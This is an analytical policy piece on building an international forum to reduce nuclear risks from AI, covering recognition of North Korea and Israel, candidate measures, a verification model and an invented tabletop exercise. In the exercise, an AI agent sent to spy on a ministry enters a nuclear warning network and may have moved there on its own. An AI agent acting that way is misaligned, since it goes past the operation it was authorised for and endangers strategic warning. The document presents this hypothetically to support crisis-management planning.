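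The least demanding arrangement would combine two of these designs, with a track 1.5 body writing drafts and officials considering them in a group that follows CEND's rules. Starting with a summit would be riskier because leaders need a nearly finished text. NTI's *Global Enterprise to Strengthen Nonproliferation and Disarmament* (2023) reports that experts had "mixed views" when they discussed a summit on nuclear risk reduction in May 2023.

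### The recognition problem

North Korea wants to be recognized as a nuclear power, a label Israel avoids. Kurt Campbell, a former US deputy secretary of state, said in November 2026 that, as he understood it, Pyongyang would consider a summit with Donald Trump only if the United States granted that recognition. He thought this would be "almost impossible" for Trump to accept and could meet opposition from both parties in Congress, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea's nuclear power recognition demand could hinder prospects for Trump-Kim summit*. In September 2025 North Korea had again called its nuclear status "irreversible", the Council for a Livable World reported.

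Governments have a serious reason not to recognize North Korea as a nuclear power. If it gained a seat as one of nine nuclear powers after announcing its withdrawal from the NPT, another government might decide to leave the treaty and build nuclear weapons too. Japan and South Korea, which have kept to the treaty although North Korean missiles can reach them, might also wonder what they had gained by their restraint.

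Israel would have the opposite difficulty, because attending a meeting of nuclear-armed states would appear to confirm that it has nuclear weapons, which its government will not do. *One Year In*, an article in Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*, notes that the United States also has a longstanding policy of not acknowledging that Israel has these weapons. American officials could therefore hardly send Israel an invitation that used the term "nuclear-armed states".

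CEND's risk-reduction subgroup dealt with part of this in a footnote. Its *Interim Measures to Reduce the Risks Associated with Nuclear Weapons* uses "nuclear-armed states" for both the five and "other possessor states", and adds that the term does not imply "a legitimization of the possession of nuclear weapons". This disclaimer could make North Korea's presence easier for others to accept, but it does not help with Israel, which does not want to be called a possessor at all.

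Organisers could instead define membership by function, for example by inviting every state that operates missile-warning radars. Israel would qualify, as would Japan and South Korea, and none of them would have to say anything about warheads. Israel already sits with Britain, France, India and the United States in the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a body for responsible AI development, so it does not object to discussing AI with them. However, such a group would be larger and would include states that have no nuclear forces to command. North Korea might also refuse to attend because membership would not give it the status it wants.

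Another option is for participants to attend in a personal capacity. The organisers would display names but no flags, publish no list of participants and let nobody speak for a government. An Israeli expert could then work on hypothetical crises, as participants did in Stockholm in 2025. North Korean participants would in practice be officials, so their personal capacity would be largely a fiction, but it would still help because both Pyongyang and Washington could deny that the meeting implied any recognition.

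Contact is also possible without membership. The American-led United Nations Command and the North Korean army exchange practical messages over a telephone line at Panmunjom, on the border between the two Koreas, even though their political dispute remains unsettled. A forum's host could similarly send North Korea each draft and invite comments. If the members agreed on an incident form, North Korea could use it without joining.

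The six-party talks that began in Beijing in 2003 are a limited precedent for including North Korea. It sat with China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, but the talks aimed to end its nuclear programme, so few people could mistake its participation for acceptance of its weapons. A forum on reducing risk would discuss how to manage the dangers of nuclear weapons while states still have them, so North Korea's participation could more easily be taken as acceptance. The forum could reasonably begin without North Korea, although this would exclude a state whose law provides for an automatic nuclear strike if its command system is in danger.

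### Five measures to start with

CEND's conclusions list dozens of possible measures, but the British conference centre Wilton Park says work is still needed on which of them states could carry out, how, and through which forum. The CEND co-chairs offered a useful test for choosing among measures, favouring those that a state could take voluntarily, that would benefit from reciprocity without requiring it, and that would not need complicated verification at first.

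A hotline for AI incidents passes most of this test, but each government would have to name an office staffed day and night, agree which events required a call, and prepare standard messages in advance. War on the Rocks traces the development of the 1963 hotline, which Washington used to communicate with Moscow during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 the two governments agreed to set up nuclear risk reduction centres, and in 2013 they extended the centres' role to cyber incidents. India and Pakistan could add AI incidents to the line that already connects their military operations chiefs. The United States and China are already setting up a separate channel.

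A hotline cannot stop a guilty government from blaming a runaway program. In October 2016, Barack Obama used the American–Russian link to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the US election, but Russia continued to deny responsibility.

National declarations on human control would be easier still, and Su and colleagues suggest that the UN Security Council could endorse them. They would be worth exchanging only if they described what people do. The European Leadership Network proposes that, at a minimum, decision-makers must know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence level, and have the time and authority to ignore it. The imaginary State B, whose leader sees only what one program recommends, could not honestly make that declaration. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise calls for agreements that turn the principle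 of human control into operational safeguards.

The best precedent for such declarations dates from 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and ships, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar promises within days. They acted quickly because they didn't negotiate a treaty or inspections. But without these, the United States could not prove its later complaints that Russia had not kept all its promises, and a declaration about software would be even harder to check.

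In a fail-safe review, a government examines its own nuclear forces for ways an accident, an intruder or a mistaken order could lead to a launch. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former American ambassador to the UN, led such a review for the Pentagon in the early 1990s, and Su and colleagues cite another American review from 2022. The European Leadership Network wants reviewers to test whether anyone could corrupt an AI system's data or output, whether responsibility is clear, and whether people can interrupt automated processes. Governments would need to repeat the review as the software changed.

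NTI promotes these reviews as a step that nuclear-armed states can take alone, even when relations are bad. Its co-chair, the former US senator Sam Nunn, points out that nine states have to avoid blunders every day. But the most useful results are also the most secret, so a rival would learn little except that a review had taken place. A forum could still agree on the questions each review should cover. European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a project that will draw up a list of safeguards, test it in tabletop exercises for American conditions, and then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether it would work there. If the forum involved those experts from the start, the questions would be less specific to the United States.

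Su and colleagues also suggest a ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, assuming that none is yet in operation. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that Russia is developing to carry a nuclear warhead, causes the most concern. Su and colleagues think a ban might have to cover every autonomous vehicle able to carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because otherwise a government could say its drone was for conventional weapons.

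States have previously banned weapons that few or none of them had deployed, as in the 1971 treaty against placing nuclear weapons on the seabed. But negotiators would struggle to define "autonomous". A ballistic missile guides itself after launch, yet nobody proposes to include it in this ban. The definition would have to depend on whether a machine can choose a target or decide to attack after people send it out. A drone that waits for an order could look identical to one that does not. Russia would also be giving up much more than states without such a project.

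Conduct rules would apply to what forces do rather than what they own. In the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, the United States and the Soviet Union promised that their ships and aircraft would keep a safe distance and not simulate attacks on each other. Their navies met every year to discuss complaints. A 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities also covered harmful interference with command and control networks, which is close to what a rule on AI agents would need to prevent. China, France, Russia and the United States have all joined a voluntary 2014 code for chance encounters at sea.

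New rules could require a crewed ship to announce that it was operating drones, or keep autonomous underwater vehicles away from another state's submarine bases. They would not cover the less visible activities that Su and colleagues list as potentially destabilising, such as the planned Australian, British and American use of AI to process sonar data about Chinese submarines. Underwater drones also can't exchange radio signals the way two captains can, and the victim of an incident may never learn who owned the drone. Computer networks have no equivalent of a safe distance, so a rule for them would have to name forbidden targets. The Strategic Foresight Group's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Measures* proposes one such rule, an agreement not to poison the data used by early-warning systems.

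### Why rivals rarely agree to be checked

Most of these measures depend on some trust, which states usually try to replace with inspection. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* why this so often fails. Inspection has to reveal enough for one side to detect cheating, but not so much that it helps that side win a war. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the states cannot make a deal, even one that would leave both better off.

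Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. Without inspections, the first state will keep a deal only if the expected punishment for cheating is at least as large as the temptation:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The left side is the punishment. S is the two states' combined gain from the deal, and therefore the largest reward for good behaviour that the cheater can lose. λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, which would reveal it, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not succeeded. On the right, k is the cost of the attempt, W is what the cheater can expect once armed, and V is what it can expect if the deal collapses. δ, a number below 1, reduces the value of future gains and losses.

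Suppose an agreement forbids a certain use of AI in missile warning. The figures here are invented, and δ is set to 1 for simplicity. A state that cheats gives up 1 unit and has a 10 per cent chance of success in a year. Success would be worth 50 units more than a collapsed deal, and the deal is worth 10. The temptation to cheat is therefore 0.1 × 50 − 1, or 4 units. The expected punishment is 10 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), where τ is the rival's chance of detecting the attempt. It reaches 4 only if that chance is at least one in three. Satellites might have that chance of detecting a missile silo. For software inside a guarded building, the chance might be 2 per cent. The expected punishment would then be about 1.2 units, less than the temptation, and the deal would fail.

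An inspector with access to the code could raise the chance of detection but might also learn which kinds of attack the software misses, so the inspected state could lose more from the visit than from having no agreement. In the model, monitoring also never produces a false accusation. Software monitoring might produce one, because a harmless update can look like a forbidden one, so the real problem is probably worse than in the model.

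Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several periods. After the Gulf War, they argue, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was still hiding weapons. Other governments were never reassured, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them. The most successful agreement of that time limited large warships, which spies could count without permission.

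AI is also harder to limit than battleships because of its civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe how states may want to restrain a military technology but keep its civilian benefits. A ban on the chips or models in a warning centre could also affect hospitals and banks, so any rule would have to apply to a particular use, which is harder to observe than the equipment.

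The table applies Coe and Vaynman's trade-off to the five measures.

| Measure | What a rival would need to observe | What this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| AI-incident hotline | That someone answers test calls | Little, though a real call may reveal a breach |
| Declaration on human control | What officers do during an alert | How long a warning takes to reach the leader |
| Fail-safe review | That it took place and led to changes | The weaknesses it found |
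| Ban on autonomous nuclear delivery systems | Whether a vehicle can attack without a further order | How it navigates and communicates |
| Conduct rules | Where ships, aircraft and drones go | Little on the surface, but submarine positions under water |

The hotline and the conduct rules for surface ships look most achievable by this standard, because each side can see whether the other is complying without access to secret facilities. These two measures also do the least to change how a state uses AI in nuclear decisions.

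Timing is another obstacle. In *Controlling Tomorrow*, Canfil (2019) argues that arms control mostly deals with weapons that at least one side already has. A leading state keeps its technology secret so that others cannot copy it. But when every state keeps secrets, the leader cannot tell how quickly its rivals are catching up, and usually finds out only when the technology is emerging or already in service. Early limits appeal only to unusually far-sighted governments that expect to lose their lead soon. Canfil tests this argument on weather weapons, deep-sea launch systems, and data about early agreements since 1850.

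AI could be such an exception. Companies publicly overtake one another's models within months, so no government can be confident of a long lead in the underlying technology. But military uses are much less visible, and a defence ministry may believe that its own data and training will keep it ahead even when its rivals have equally good models, in which case it would prefer to wait.

Bad relations alone do not rule out an agreement. According to a War on the Rocks article on the history of arms control, states have reached agreements both when relations were tense and when they were better. But mutual interest can be too simple an explanation for these agreements, according to the article, because a deal has to balance openness with secrecy. Coe and Vaynman identify the same difficulty, which favours starting with a measure that requires very little openness.

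### A first meeting on one incident

The following meeting is invented. A new track 1.5 body brings together three people from each of eight nuclear-armed states: an official in a private capacity, a retired officer who has worked in a warning centre, and an engineer. Two engineers from countries without nuclear weapons join them, for a total of 26 participants. The host sends the papers to North Korea. The participants discuss a single incident for two days, and nobody may reveal who said what.

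At 02:10, technicians in State E find an AI agent in a network that carries radar data to the country's warning centre. It entered with a contractor's password and is copying files. They trace its commands to a commercial data centre in State F, whose navy is holding a large exercise nearby. The technicians do not know whether the agent has changed any data, and F's government is unaware that it exists.

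The Straits Times reports that Sisson and Jiang, the American and Chinese experts who proposed safeguards for such cases, warn that leaders might have only minutes to judge whether the other government had attacked. The participants have two days, so they can work through the incident more slowly.

| Session | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, morning | Agree on terms for this incident | One page, with disagreements marked |
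| Day 1, afternoon | Play the first six hours in mixed groups | A list of what each side needed to know, and when |
| Day 2, morning | Draft a notification form and a reply | Two short forms |
| Day 2, afternoon | Replay the incident with the forms | Corrections, and a contact in each capital |

**Common terms.** The participants begin with "warning network", which some would apply to every radar and cable and others only to the software in the warning centre. For this purpose they can define it as any network whose data may reach the people who assess a missile attack, without settling what belongs to nuclear command in general. They separate "intrusion", which means unauthorised entry, from "interference", which means changing or blocking data. E has confirmed an intrusion but not interference, and an officer who confuses the two may tell the leader that the radars are under attack.

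"Authorised" is harder to define. F's intelligence service might have sent the agent to spy on a ministry, and the agent might then have moved into the warning network on its own. F could truthfully say that it had not authorised an attack on the network, even though it had authorised the operation. The participants therefore agree on four possible answers: F ordered entry into this network, F ordered an operation that went beyond its target, F ordered nothing, or F does not yet know.

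**The first six hours.** Each group includes people from several states, and nobody plays their own country. In one group, E's team calls F after 20 minutes and asks whether F is responsible. F's team truthfully says it knows nothing, which doesn't help E. In another group, E's team stays silent to avoid admitting the breach and puts its missile crews on higher alert. F's satellites detect the preparations. F's team doesn't know what caused them and suspects that E is using the naval exercise as a pretext.

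When the groups compare findings, the engineers point out that E needs an action from F more than a denial. F can order the data centre to cut off the agent's account, and E's technicians can see whether the commands stop. This would end the copying, and E could confirm this without trusting F or showing it the network. It would not prove that F was innocent, because a guilty government could do the same.

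The next morning the participants draft a notice form short enough for a tired duty officer to complete in ten minutes. The table shows how E might fill it in.

| Field | E's entry |
|---|---|
| Time and number | 02:50, first notice |
| What was found | An AI agent; human direction unknown |
| System affected | May affect strategic warning |
| Effect | Intrusion confirmed; interference unknown |
| Apparent source | A data centre in F, address attached |
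| Request | Stop commands from this address and preserve all records |
| E's own steps | Network isolated; warnings checked against a second source |
| Reply needed | Within 30 minutes |
| Standard statement | This notice is not an accusation |

On the reply form, F states when it received the notice, what it has done, which of the four answers on authorisation applies, and when it will send an update. F must be allowed to answer "not yet known" at first, or its officials will be tempted to issue a denial that they later have to withdraw.

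The participants disagree most about the third line. Several refuse to tell a rival that an intruder has reached a warning network, because the rival might exploit the weakness. Others reply that without this information F might leave the notice until morning. They compromise on "may affect strategic warning", which conveys the urgency without naming a radar, a program or a location. The participants also consider a line saying that E had not raised its nuclear alert level. It would be reassuring, but the retired officers doubt that any government would let a duty officer send it, so they leave it optional.

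When the game is replayed with the forms, F receives the notice at 02:50 and has the account closed at 03:15. Two minutes later, E's technicians see the commands stop. E still does not know whether the agent altered any radar data, so its officers must rely on the second source until they have checked. E also can't rule out that F sent the agent, or that a third state routed the agent's commands through F to start a quarrel. In the earlier game, E had raised its alert by this time, but now it has a reason to wait for F's next update.

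The replay exposes some faults in the forms. An enemy could send dozens of false notices to keep duty officers busy, so the forms need a way to confirm the sender. The 30-minute deadline is useless once a missile is in the air, so the forms can help India and Pakistan only if one of them discovers an intrusion before anyone fires.

The participants end by naming an official in each capital to receive the drafts and by choosing the next case, which could involve a false report instead of an intruder. War on the Rocks mentions an AI-generated intelligence report that reportedly came close to starting a war between China and the United States in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran. In the meantime, any two of the governments could send each other a blank form once a month, at an unannounced hour, and record how long each reply took.
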